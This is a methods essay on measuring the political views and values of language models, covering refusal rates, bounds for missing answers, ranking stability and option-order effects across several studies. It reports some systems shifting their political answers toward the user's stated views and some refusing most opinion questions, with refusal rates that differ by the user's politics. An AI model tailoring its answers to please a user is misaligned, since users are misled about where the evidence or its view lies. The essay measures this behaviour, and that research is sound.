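| System | Replies refused | Answered, strongly liberal user | Answered, strongly conservative user | Shift toward the user, answers only | Shift, refusals scored as 5 |
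|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 7% | 90% | 76% | 0.79 | 0.70 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 92% | 5% | 35% | 0.30 | 0.02 |
| Grok 4.3 | 85% | 24% | 14% | 0.73 | 0.15 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 76% | 26% | 16% | 1.53 | 0.36 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 78% | 31% | 9% | 0.43 | 0.20 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 100% | 0% | 0% | None | None |

The shift is how many points the answers move toward the user's side for each of the four steps from strongly conservative to strongly liberal.

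GPT-5.5 answered almost everyone and adjusted its answers to their politics, averaging 8.40 for strongly liberal users and 4.82 for strongly conservative ones. Gemma refused all 900 times. Claude answered strongly conservative users about a third of the time and hardly anyone else, and some of those answers supported legal abortion while others opposed it. Grok averaged 4.05 for strongly liberal users, which is still not a pro-choice score, and 0.07 for strongly conservative ones.

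Scoring refusals as 5 makes every system except GPT-5.5 look almost unaffected by who the user is. On climate change, the same rule exaggerated Gemma's shift, raising it from 0.20 to 0.69. Gemma refused to answer climate sceptics about half the time but gave nearly everyone else the scientific consensus. The answers it did give differed much less than the higher figure suggests.

A system's refusals on abortion did not predict its refusals on other topics. On Catalan independence, DeepSeek refused 35 percent of the time and Claude refused 96 percent, and Claude's rate did not clearly differ between users. On Nazism, the judges found two refusals in 2,608 replies. All six systems moved toward the user's taste in pizza, including those that said least about abortion.

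At the end of the abortion conversations, the user also asked about gun access, which neither side had mentioned. Only Grok's answers about guns followed the user's views on abortion, and that result was no longer statistically significant when Claude Opus 4.8 was the only judge.

Timoneda had also saved conversations with an older model, Grok 3, from February 2026. With refusals scored as 5, Grok 3's average on abortion was 5.10, close to Grok 4.3's 4.72 in July. But the average for answers to strongly liberal users fell from 9.24 with Grok 3 to 4.41 with Grok 4.3. These two averages come from only 34 and 44 answers, and nobody can collect more from Grok 3 because xAI no longer offers it.

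### Worst-case bounds

The previous section's example was a model whose answers averaged 20 on a scale from 0 (left) to 100 (right) and which refused 40 percent of the items. Midpoint imputation gave it a score of 32. To find worst-case bounds, the researcher fills every gap with the lowest possible score, and then does the same with the highest. If *r* is the share of missing answers:

lower bound = (1 − *r*) × average of the answered items + *r* × lowest possible score

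upper bound = (1 − *r*) × average of the answered items + *r* × highest possible score

The lower bound is 0.6 × 20 + 0.4 × 0 = 12, and the upper bound is 0.6 × 20 + 0.4 × 100 = 52. The true average could lie anywhere between them. The distance between the bounds is always the share of missing answers times the length of the scale, here 0.4 × 100 = 40 points. If the model refuses the same items in further runs, those runs make the average of 20 for the answered items more precise but do not narrow the range.

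The other model in that example averaged 80 with the same refusal rate, so its bounds are 48 and 88. The two ranges overlap between 48 and 52, so the models could have the same average over all items, even though one looks firmly left-wing and the other firmly right-wing. If each had refused less than 37.5 percent of the items, the ranges would not overlap.

Under the weights that Debevc and colleagues reconstructed for the Political Compass Test, if a model refused five economic statements, its economic coordinate would be known only to within about 5.6 points on a 20-point scale.

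Timoneda applied the same idea to the shift toward the user in an extreme-bounds test, which places every refused answer at whichever end of the scale weakens the shift most. Five systems gave some answers on both contested topics, and three of the ten resulting shifts stayed above zero: GPT-5.5's on abortion (at least 0.32) and on Catalan independence (at least 1.15), and DeepSeek's on Catalan independence (at least 0.69). Claude's shift on abortion could be anything from −2.55 to 2.59.

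### Lee bounds

Lee bounds are narrower because they add an assumption. The economist David Lee published the method in 2009 for problems such as measuring how job training affects wages, when people without a job have no wage to record. In Timoneda's audit, the assumption is that a system would answer a conservative user in every conversation where it would answer a liberal one, or the other way round.

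Suppose a system answers 2 of 10 liberal users, with a score of 6 both times, and 5 of 10 conservative users, with scores of 1, 2, 3, 5 and 9. The averages are 6 and 4, a difference of 2. Under the assumption, two of the five conservative answers come from conversations that the system would have answered for either user, and the other three are extra. Nobody knows which three, so the researcher tries both extremes:

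- Removing the three highest scores leaves 1 and 2, which average 1.5. The difference is then 4.5.
- Removing the three lowest scores leaves 5 and 9, which average 7. The difference is then −1.

For the conversations that would get an answer either way, the true difference lies between −1 and 4.5. The table gives both kinds of bounds for the real systems. Each range is for the average answer about abortion to strongly liberal users minus the average answer to strongly conservative ones:

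| System | Worst-case bounds | Lee bounds |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 1.47 to 4.89 | 3.53 to 3.66 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | −6.26 to 9.51 | 7.77 to 8.39 |
| Grok 4.3 | −7.67 to 8.58 | 3.32 to 4.61 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | −7.11 to 8.88 | 1.15 to 2.19 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | −7.95 to 8.13 | −0.43 to 4.57 |

Claude answered strongly conservative users about seven times as often as strongly liberal ones, so the method removes 86 percent of its answers to the conservative users. The resulting range for the difference between the two groups' answers includes zero. The study therefore shows that whether Claude answered depended on the user, but it doesn't show that the content of its answers did.

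For DeepSeek, Grok and Mistral, the conclusion depends on the assumption, which is hard to check. Timoneda cites the difference in refusal rates between identities as evidence for the assumption. But DeepSeek could have answered 26 percent of liberals and 16 percent of conservatives for unrelated reasons, with little overlap between the two sets of conversations. Grok's answer rate did not rise or fall steadily across the five identities. By GPT-5.5's labels, it was 29 percent for strongly liberal users, 7 percent for undecided ones, 33 percent for moderately conservative ones and 16 percent for strongly conservative ones.

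The assumption also made more sense in its original setting, because a job seeker has skills and a work history with or without the training. The 50 conversations for one identity all follow the same script and differ only through random sampling, so it is unclear what it would mean for "the same conversation" to get an answer under another identity. Questionnaires largely avoid this problem. Their items stay the same when the prompt changes, so a researcher can directly compare the items a model answered under both prompts.

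### Three readings of a refusal

All of these bounds treat a refusal as an unknown answer on the scale. This is reasonable if the refusal hides a preference, but less so if refusing is the model's own considered answer or the result of a developer's policy.

Systems often took a side when the user insisted or when the question was less direct, which is the main evidence for a hidden preference. DeepSeek answered 19 percent of the opening questions about Catalan independence, and 95 and 97 percent of the two follow-ups. In the abortion conversations, it often took a side before the user asked anything. Its replies to the user's last statement of opinion averaged 2.92 for strongly conservative users and 6.91 for strongly liberal ones.

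But the answers largely matched the user's views. On Catalan independence, DeepSeek's average ranged from 1.74 for the strongest opponents to 9.81 for the strongest supporters. If DeepSeek has a preference behind its refusals, it is not a single position that a researcher could recover and include in the score.

A refusal could also be a complete answer, expressing the view that an AI system should not take sides on abortion, for instance. Gemma's behaviour fits this reading, because it never stated a position however hard the user pressed. A general claim to have no opinions fits less well, since the systems gave opinions about pizza.

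Claude's refusals are harder to explain by a principle about the role of AI, because such a principle should apply equally to liberals and conservatives. Claude may have been reacting to an extreme demand rather than to the user's politics. The strongly conservative user calls for a ban on abortion with no exceptions, and all of Claude's replies argued for exceptions, such as rape or ectopic pregnancy. However, the strongly liberal user's demand that abortion be "legal, full stop" is about as absolute, and Claude's replies to it rarely took a side.

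Most of Claude's refusals match a policy Anthropic has published. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) lists character traits the company has rewarded in training since early 2024. One describes a model that is generally happy to give opinions but, on subjects such as abortion, gun control and immigration, provides information and different perspectives without taking sides. This would explain why Claude had a view on pineapple but refused 92 percent of the time on abortion and 84 percent on guns. The policy does not explain why conservatives got more answers. As Timoneda notes, neither Anthropic's text nor OpenAI's covers how a model should treat users whose politics it has inferred.

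OpenAI's policy matches its model's behaviour less closely. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) counts it as bias when a model presents political opinions as its own or declines, without a valid reason, to engage with a political question. OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how the company wants its models to behave, describes refusing to discuss a topic as "itself a form of agenda" (quoted in Maginative's *7 Key Takeaways from OpenAI’s New Model Spec Update*). A model that avoided both kinds of bias would discuss abortion fully without giving a view of its own, and Timoneda's judges would label that reply a refusal. Yet GPT-5.5 took a position in more than 90 percent of its replies.

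The user's insistence doesn't fully explain this. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* says that users and developers can override most of the guidelines, and *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* lists the objective point of view among the user-level rules, but GPT-5.5 also answered almost every opening question in the no-persona condition, before anyone had pressed it. A published policy is therefore a poor substitute for measuring what the model does.

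Researchers also cannot rely on the reason a model gives for refusing. In tests for the Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?*, some refusals cited legal, policy or safety reasons, while others were very short and gave no explanation. Such reasons are learned replies, like the disclaimer about having no opinions, so they are weak evidence of what caused the refusal.

The developer's policy and the model's own answer are hard to separate, because a developer carries out its policy partly by training the model to respond that way. Under either reading of a refusal, no answer is missing for scoring, so the researcher should report the refusal rate instead of bounds. Bounds are useful for a different question, such as what the model would choose if software forced it to pick an option.

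### Refusals beside even-handedness

Developers' own tests also report refusals separately, but they measure something different. Anthropic's test measures even-handedness, meaning whether a model gives equally helpful replies to requests from opposing political sides. Anthropic gave six models 1,350 pairs of these requests, for example for a persuasive essay, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of the six, graded the replies. It separately recorded whether the replies acknowledged opposing perspectives and whether the model refused. The refusal rate was 3 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 5 percent for Claude Opus 4.1 and 9 percent for Llama 4 Maverick.

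In May 2026 Phan and colleagues published results for newer models on Anthropic's public set of requests:

| Model | Even-handedness | Refusals | Opposing perspectives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 91% | 8% | 37% |
| GPT-5.5 | 90% | 1% | 37% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 90% | 3% | 42% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 82% | 7% | 27% |
| Grok 4.3 | 53% | 10% | 30% |

Gemini and GPT-5.5 have nearly the same score for even-handedness, although Gemini refused eight times as often. This is possible because a model that refuses both requests in a pair can still be treating the two sides alike. Grok refused only 10 percent of the time, so its low score must come mostly from unequal help.

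Claude Opus 4.7 refused 3 percent of these requests, while Claude Opus 4.8 refused to give a view on abortion 92 percent of the time in Timoneda's study. This difference probably has more to do with the kind of request than with the model version, since a model can write a persuasive essay for either side without giving a view of its own. A developer can therefore accurately report that its model almost never refuses political requests, even if the same model answers hardly any of the questions on a researcher's value questionnaire.

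### Whether wide bounds are worth reporting

Worst-case bounds are not very informative for a system that refuses most questions. Claude's range of −7.95 to 8.13 covers most of the possible differences, from −10 to 10. The extremes are also implausible, because they require every refused answer to liberals to be at one end of the scale and every refused answer to conservatives to be at the other. A researcher who has to compare 20 models may reasonably find such a range unhelpful and go back to a filled-in average.

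But the filled-in average uses the same answers, so all of its extra precision comes from the value the researcher chose. Starting with the full range and narrowing it with stated assumptions is more informative. In the example with bounds of 12 and 52, assuming that none of the missing answers is to the right of centre narrows the range to 12 to 32. Assuming instead that the average of the missing answers is within 10 points of the average of the recorded ones gives 16 to 24. Readers who doubt either assumption can still use the full range.

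A wide range can also show which of two scores is higher. In Barmettler's study of Swiss referendums, Mistral Large's yes rate has bounds of 48 and 90 percent in Romansh, and its recorded rate in German is 17 percent. Unless the model refused more than about 37 percent of the German prompts, its yes rate was higher in Romansh, whatever the missing votes would have been.

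## Whether profiles and rankings survive these choices

Changing the frame, the answer format or the missing-data rule usually changes the measured score. How much that matters depends on what the study concludes. It may report the score itself, such as −4 on an economic axis, describe the shape of a model's profile, meaning the order of its values, such as benevolence above power, or rank several models on one value.

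Here are two invented models with scores from 0 to 5 under two instruction frames:

| | "Your opinion" | "An average human being" |
|---|---|---|
| Model A, care | 4.0 | 4.5 |
| Model A, authority | 2.0 | 3.5 |
| Model B, care | 3.0 | 3.5 |
| Model B, authority | 2.5 | 4.0 |

Every score changes with the frame, but the rankings stay the same because model A always scores higher than model B on care and lower on authority. Model A's profile also keeps the same order, with care above authority, while the order in model B's profile reverses.

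### Comparing rankings with Kendall's W

The usual measure of agreement between several rankings is Kendall's *W*. Suppose a researcher ranks *n* models under *m* conditions, such as different prompts. Each model's ranks are added up, and *S* measures how far these sums lie from their average:

*S* = sum over the models of (rank sum − average rank sum)²

*W* = 12*S* / [*m*² × (*n*³ − *n*)]

If three prompts rank four models ABCD, ACBD and BACD, the rank sums are 4, 6, 8 and 12, which average 7.5. *S* is then 35 and *W* is 420 / 540 = 0.78. Identical rankings give a *W* of 1. Tied ranks require a small correction.

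Random rankings do not give 0. Their average *W* is 1/*m*, which is 0.25 for four conditions and 0.5 for two, so a *W* of 0.5 can mean moderate agreement or none at all. A conversion makes the figures easier to compare:

average rank correlation between two conditions = (*mW* − 1) / (*m* − 1)

This is 1 for identical orders and averages 0 for random ones. In the example it is 0.67. *W* is 0.95 for the nine models in HumanAgencyBench's comparison of four system prompts, although the autonomy prompt raised all their scores.

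### Twenty models in four roles

*GYROval*, published in September 2026, uses 224 short scenarios to test how stable rankings are. In each, the model chooses between two acceptable courses of action that lean toward opposite ends of one of two axes. The axes are based on the Inglehart–Welzel map and run from obedient to emancipative values and from sacred to secular values. The score is the share of choices that lean toward the emancipative or secular end, from 0 to 1.

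Each scenario puts the model in one of four roles: advising somebody, acting as their agent, choosing on their behalf or judging what another person did. The scenarios also cover seven topics and eight aspects of the two axes, such as autonomy and scepticism, with one scenario for each combination of role, topic and aspect. The researchers gave the scenarios to twenty models at a temperature of 0, at least 30 times each. Eleven of the models also answered a Russian translation and repeated the English test at the temperature their developers recommend.

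| What changed | Conditions | *W* expected by chance | *W*, emancipative / secular | Average rank correlation, emancipative / secular |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Role | 4 | 0.25 | 0.74 / 0.51 | 0.65 / 0.35 |
| Topic | 7 | 0.14 | 0.65 / 0.50 | 0.59 / 0.41 |
| Language | 2 | 0.50 | 0.95 / 0.90 | 0.90 / 0.79 |
| Temperature | 2 | 0.50 | 0.98 / 0.99 | 0.97 / 0.99 |

All eight values of *W* are higher than at least 95 percent of random rankings would produce, but that is a low bar. Claude Sonnet 4.5 came first or second in every role on both axes, but T-lite ranged from 19th to 4th on the emancipative axis, and gpt-oss-120b from 4th to 18th on the secular one. The study compares its correlations with the stability of people's values, which Kovač and colleagues put at 0.66 between the ages of 20 and 28. The models' correlations across roles come close to that on only one axis, and they involve no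 passage of time.

Some of the changes in ranking would occur even if the role made no difference, because each role has its own 28 scenarios per axis, and a new set of scenarios will reorder closely matched models. By swapping scenarios between roles, the researchers estimated that perfectly steady models would reach a correlation of about 0.80 on the emancipative axis and 0.56 on the secular one. The measured correlations were clearly lower than both estimates.

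Whether such results count as stable depends on what they are compared with. Trhlik and colleagues, whose work *GYROval* discusses, found an average *W* of 0.66 for nine models in five deployment contexts and concluded that the ranking does not hold. *GYROval* reports a *W* of 0.69 across roles, with the two axes combined, and concludes that the ranking does hold. *GYROval* compares its figure with chance, while Trhlik and colleagues had perfect agreement in mind. The models in Trhlik and colleagues' study also had nearly equal scores, so tiny changes could reorder them.

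The scores themselves varied a good deal with the model's role and the topic. Averaged over the models, the share of emancipative or secular choices was 0.57 when the model acted as an agent, 0.62 when it chose for somebody, 0.67 when it gave advice and 0.80 when it judged another person. By topic, the share ranged from 0.55 on science to 0.76 on family. Both spreads exceed 20 percent of the scale, so a score of 0.65 is hard to interpret without knowing the mix of roles and topics that produced it.

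No scenario appears in two roles, so the role may not have caused the whole shift. Perhaps the emancipative option was more attractive in the scenarios about judging others. Putting the same situation to a model in all four roles would show whether the role caused the whole shift.

The same problem affects the study's figures for single models. It defines role sensitivity as the gap between a model's highest and lowest scores across the four roles. This gap ranged from 0.071 for DeepSeek v3.2 to 0.461 for GigaChat 2 Max on the emancipative axis, a 6.5-fold difference, and from 0.094 to 0.500 on the secular axis. But if each role had a random set of 28 scenarios, a model that ignored its role and picked the emancipative option in 65 percent of scenarios would still have an average gap of about 0.19. The largest gaps are hard to explain by chance, but the smallest are below what chance would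 typically produce, so the 6.5-fold figure is more precise than the data support.

### The same analysis in 48 variants

Any single analysis depends on decisions that another researcher might reasonably have made differently. One remedy, often called a multiverse analysis, is to run every reasonable combination and see whether the conclusion changes. The *GYROval* researchers ran 48 variants, built from choices such as these:

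- keep or delete one scenario that they had accidentally entered twice
- average the scenarios' shares, or pool all the replies
- keep or drop scenarios with fewer than five valid replies
- exclude unusable replies, or fill in the answer the model gave most often to that scenario

The results hardly changed. For roles, *W* stayed between 0.716 and 0.741 on the emancipative axis and between 0.504 and 0.514 on the secular one. For topics, the ranges were 0.631 to 0.651 and 0.497 to 0.498, respectively. Filling in unusable replies instead of excluding them changed *W* by at most 0.005.

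This is good evidence that the result does not depend on the choice of formula, but it provides little evidence about refusals. Only 2,658 of the English replies (1.8 percent) were unusable, and only 51 of those were explicit refusals. In 38 cases, a model gave no usable answer to a scenario in any of its 30 runs, so these 1,140 replies stayed missing because there was no common answer to copy. The other 1,518 could be filled in with the model's usual answer, but this barely changes its score because the typical model already repeats itself about 99.5 percent of the time at a temperature of 0.

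The rule would matter more for a model that refuses often, as Mistral did in Barmettler's Romansh referendums. All 48 variants also start from the same replies, so they cannot show the effect of rewording the question or reordering the options.

### A preference for the second option

The most serious weakness in *GYROval* is that the researchers never reversed the order of the options in the main test. In 141 scenarios, they could tell from the wording which option represented the emancipative or secular end, and that option came second in 129 of them (91.5 percent). The second options were also slightly longer on average and contained more hedging words.

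A model that always picked the second option would therefore score about 0.915 on those scenarios in every role and in both languages, whatever its values, and its rank would look very stable. A weaker tendency to pick the second option would add a roughly constant amount to a model's score and also make its rank look stable. The published figures cannot separate the two explanations, because for each role the average share of second options matches the average value score to within 0.006.

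The habit cannot fully explain the scores, since a model that ignored the content would not have scored differently on science and family. The researchers mention a pilot study that used both orders and found no substantial effect. But they kept no record of how many scenarios or which models it included, so nobody can tell how large an effect it would have missed. Because the answers were so repetitive, 15 runs in each order would have been more informative than 30 in one.

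A fixed habit of answering can give a language model a steady rank even if the model has no steady value, and such habits can be very strong. Meyer and colleagues, whose results the study summarises, gave 56 models questionnaires with some statements worded for a trait and others worded against it. In people, average agreement with the two kinds of statement correlated between −0.69 and −0.82, so those who agreed with one kind tended to disagree with the other. Among the models the correlation was between +0.61 and +0.81, so a model that agreed with one kind tended to agree with the other too.

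*STONIC* (Chetvergov, Ukolov and colleagues, 2026) did present options in both orders. Position affected the choice in all 18 models with enough data for the test. The share of choices going to the second option ranged from 34 percent, in the model that most favored the first, to 61 percent, in the model that most favored the second. This 27-point gap is nearly as wide as the range of overall scores in *GYROval*, from 0.55 to 0.84. The two studies tested different models, but a position effect that large could reorder much of a ranking.

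### The order of values within a model

Rankings compare models on one value at a time, but Chetvergov and colleagues (August 2026) asked whether a single model shows the same order of values when it rates, chooses and writes. They tested 35 configurations, each an open-weight model with fixed settings, on 5,144 situations from four existing collections. Fifteen of the configurations were base models.

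For each situation, the model did three things in separate requests:

- It rated ready-made replies or actions one at a time, on a six-step scale.
- It chose between two of them, in both orders.
- It wrote a short answer of its own, without seeing any options.

Other language models then estimated which of Schwartz's ten basic values (an older, shorter list than the 19 in the revised questionnaire) each text expressed. The researchers treated unreadable replies as missing data instead of giving them a neutral score. They considered a finding supported only if at least 80 percent of the data in each of the four collections were valid and the finding passed other checks.

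The ratings predicted the choices fairly well. In the median configuration, the model chose the option it had rated higher about 73 percent of the time, counting ties as half. The result could be calculated for 17 configurations, and in ten of them it passed every check.

The order of the ten values was less consistent. For the 17 configurations with complete data, the median rank correlations were:

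| Profiles compared | Median correlation |
|---|---|
| Ratings and choices | 0.73 |
| Ratings and free text | 0.43 |
| Choices and free text | 0.50 |

GLM-4.7's top two values, for example, were stimulation and benevolence in its ratings, self-direction and benevolence in its choices, and security and achievement in its own writing, so an average of the three profiles would not match any of them.

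None of the 17 configurations passed the 80 percent rule for these profile comparisons, so Chetvergov and colleagues treat the correlations as exploratory. Besides the missing replies, many value labels were missing, because the main labelling method found no value in 47 percent of the free answers, compared with about 3 percent for the four alternatives. Three human annotators agreed only moderately about which values 200 of the answers expressed.

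Poor labels would lower the correlations with free text even if the models' priorities never changed. Using the same ready-made options and labels for both ratings and choices also raises the correlation between them. The gap between 0.73 and 0.43 therefore overstates how much a model's priorities change when it writes free text.

Chetvergov and colleagues also had the models fill in the 40-item Portrait Values Questionnaire. In 14 configurations they could compare the resulting profile with the one from free text, and the median correlation was 0.04. The labelling problem applies here too, and the portraits and the situations cover different subjects. Even so, this result gives no support for using the questionnaire's ranking of values to summarise what these models write.

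When Chetvergov and colleagues later set a model's own answer against the ready-made ones, the model usually preferred its own, and did so very consistently. They scored +1 if it picked its own answer in both orders, −1 if it picked the other both times, and 0 if its choice depended on the order. The median was 0.79. Models showed this preference even where the values in their writing differed from those in their ratings, so consistent behaviour is not enough to show a consistent profile.

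Tang, Pan and colleagues, in *Probing the Plasticity and Correlation of LLM Value Systems*, also concluded that a model's value ranking is not stable, after testing six kinds of prompt intended to shift its values. Because the prompts were meant to change the model's values, this result doesn't show whether the ranking would also change if a researcher changed only the answer format.

### How much depends on the model and how much on the prompt

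On rankings of models, the strongest claim for stability comes from Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Political Alignment in Large Language Models*. They gave seven models the Political Compass Test and two similar questionnaires, SapplyValues and 8Values. The prompt opened the statement with one of the ten wordings that Röttger and colleagues had used, such as "What is your view" or "How do you perceive". They then calculated how much of the variation in scores came from each source:

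model's share = variation between the models' averages / total variation

phrasing's share = variation between the wordings' averages / total variation

On the five highlighted axes, differences between models account for 90 to 98 percent of the variation, and differences in phrasing account for 0.4 to 1.7 percent. The one exception in a fuller breakdown is the authority axis of SapplyValues, where the model's share is 73 percent, though phrasing still accounts for only about 1 percent.

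This seems to contradict Röttger and colleagues, who moved single models about three points across the compass by changing the wording. Part of the explanation is that a shift's share of the variation depends on how large the total variation is. In the study by Sakhawat and colleagues, average economic coordinates ran from −6.3 for Gemini 2.5 Flash to +3.0 for Grok 4.1 Fast. When models differ by as much as nine points, a one-point shift in a single model adds very little to the total variation.

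Phrasing's share also counts only movement that the models have in common. Take two invented models:

| | "Your view" | "Perceive" |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | −6 | −4 |
| Model B | −1 | −3 |

The average is −3.5 for both wordings, so under the formula wording accounts for none of the variation. Yet each model moved two points, in opposite directions, and the gap between them shrank from five points to one. The formula attributes 69 percent of the variation to the model and 31 percent to the interaction, meaning how each model reacts to each wording. Mistral and GPT-3.5 also reacted in opposite ways in the tests by Röttger and colleagues. Sakhawat and colleagues ran each wording only once per model, so they cannot separate such reactions from random variation.

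However, the economic coordinates within each model had a standard deviation of only 0.1 to 0.4 points over the ten wordings, so cancelling out is not the main reason for the result. These models moved less than those in the earlier study. They are newer, and the opening line was a small part of a longer prompt that described an academic survey, listed the answer codes and allowed only a code in reply.

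The rest of the prompt may have mattered more than the choice of opening line. Gemini 2.5 Flash also took the test ten times with no opening line, and its average economic coordinate was −5.3, compared with −6.3 with the opening lines. This one-point difference is several times the typical difference among the ten lines, though the two sets of runs may have taken place at different times.

Kamal and colleagues found statistically significant effects of phrasing on both the Political Compass Test and 8Values. Phrasing could still account for only a small share of the variation, because such an effect can be small compared with the differences between models.

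Bućan, Sočec and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Alignment Controllability in LLMs via Political Axes*, found almost the reverse when they kept the wording fixed and varied the political persona in the system prompt. They tested seven models with 12 personas, from moderate to extreme, and once without any. The persona accounted for 88 percent of the variation on the economic axis and 93 percent on the axis from progress to tradition, while the model accounted for less than 3 percent on each.

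Both results can be right, as Bućan and colleagues point out. Most of the variation will come from the models if researchers switch between ten near-synonyms, but from the personas if they switch between personas ranging from revolutionary left to hardline authoritarian. A statement such as "the model explains 90 percent" is therefore incomplete unless it gives the range of prompts tested. In this study, the way each model reacted to each persona accounted for another 8 percent of the variation on the economic axis and 5 percent on the other, more than differences between the models' averages did.

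A stable total can also hide changes in individual answers. *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026) compared the stances nine models took on 24 political issues when asked directly and when prompted in four other ways. The stance changed at least once in 98 of the 216 combinations of model and issue.

The choice of questionnaire can also alter a ranking. In the tests by Sakhawat and colleagues, the economic axes of the three questionnaires correlated at 0.91 or 0.92, so they put the models in much the same order. The social axis of the Political Compass, however, correlated at only 0.03 with the authority axis of SapplyValues, and at 0.72 with the SapplyValues axis of cultural progressivism. The two tests would therefore produce quite different lists of the most authoritarian models.

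### What a study needs to report

The information a reader needs depends on the claim:

| Claim | What should accompany it |
|---|---|
| A score | The complete text the model received, the model version, date and settings, the range of scores over several wordings and both option orders, and bounds for the missing answers |
| The shape of a profile | The order of the values in at least one other answer format, the coverage for each value, and the method for scoring any free text |
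| A rank | Results for all the models on the same items and prompts, the gaps between them, and how far each one moves between conditions |

Every study should also publish its rule for recognising an answer and the number of non-answers on each item at the first attempt. Bućan and colleagues record refusals, unreadable replies, empty replies and technical failures separately, and never score any of them as neutral. Neutral answers should also be counted separately, because models differ greatly in how often they give them. Without a persona, Qwen3.6 Max Preview chose the neutral option for 82 percent of the items and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite for 6 percent.

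Chetvergov and colleagues propose publishing a "measurement card" instead of an overall score. The card lists the effects that passed the checks, the coverage, the sensitivity to option order, the scoring method and the claim that the evidence supports. If coverage is too low, the card marks the comparison as unmeasured, so readers don't mistake a lack of data for a lack of relationship.

Most of these checks require relatively few replies. Testing ten wordings of each of the 62 Political Compass statements, with the options in both orders, takes 1,240 replies per model. *GYROval* collected 6,750 English replies from most of its models, all with one wording and one option order.
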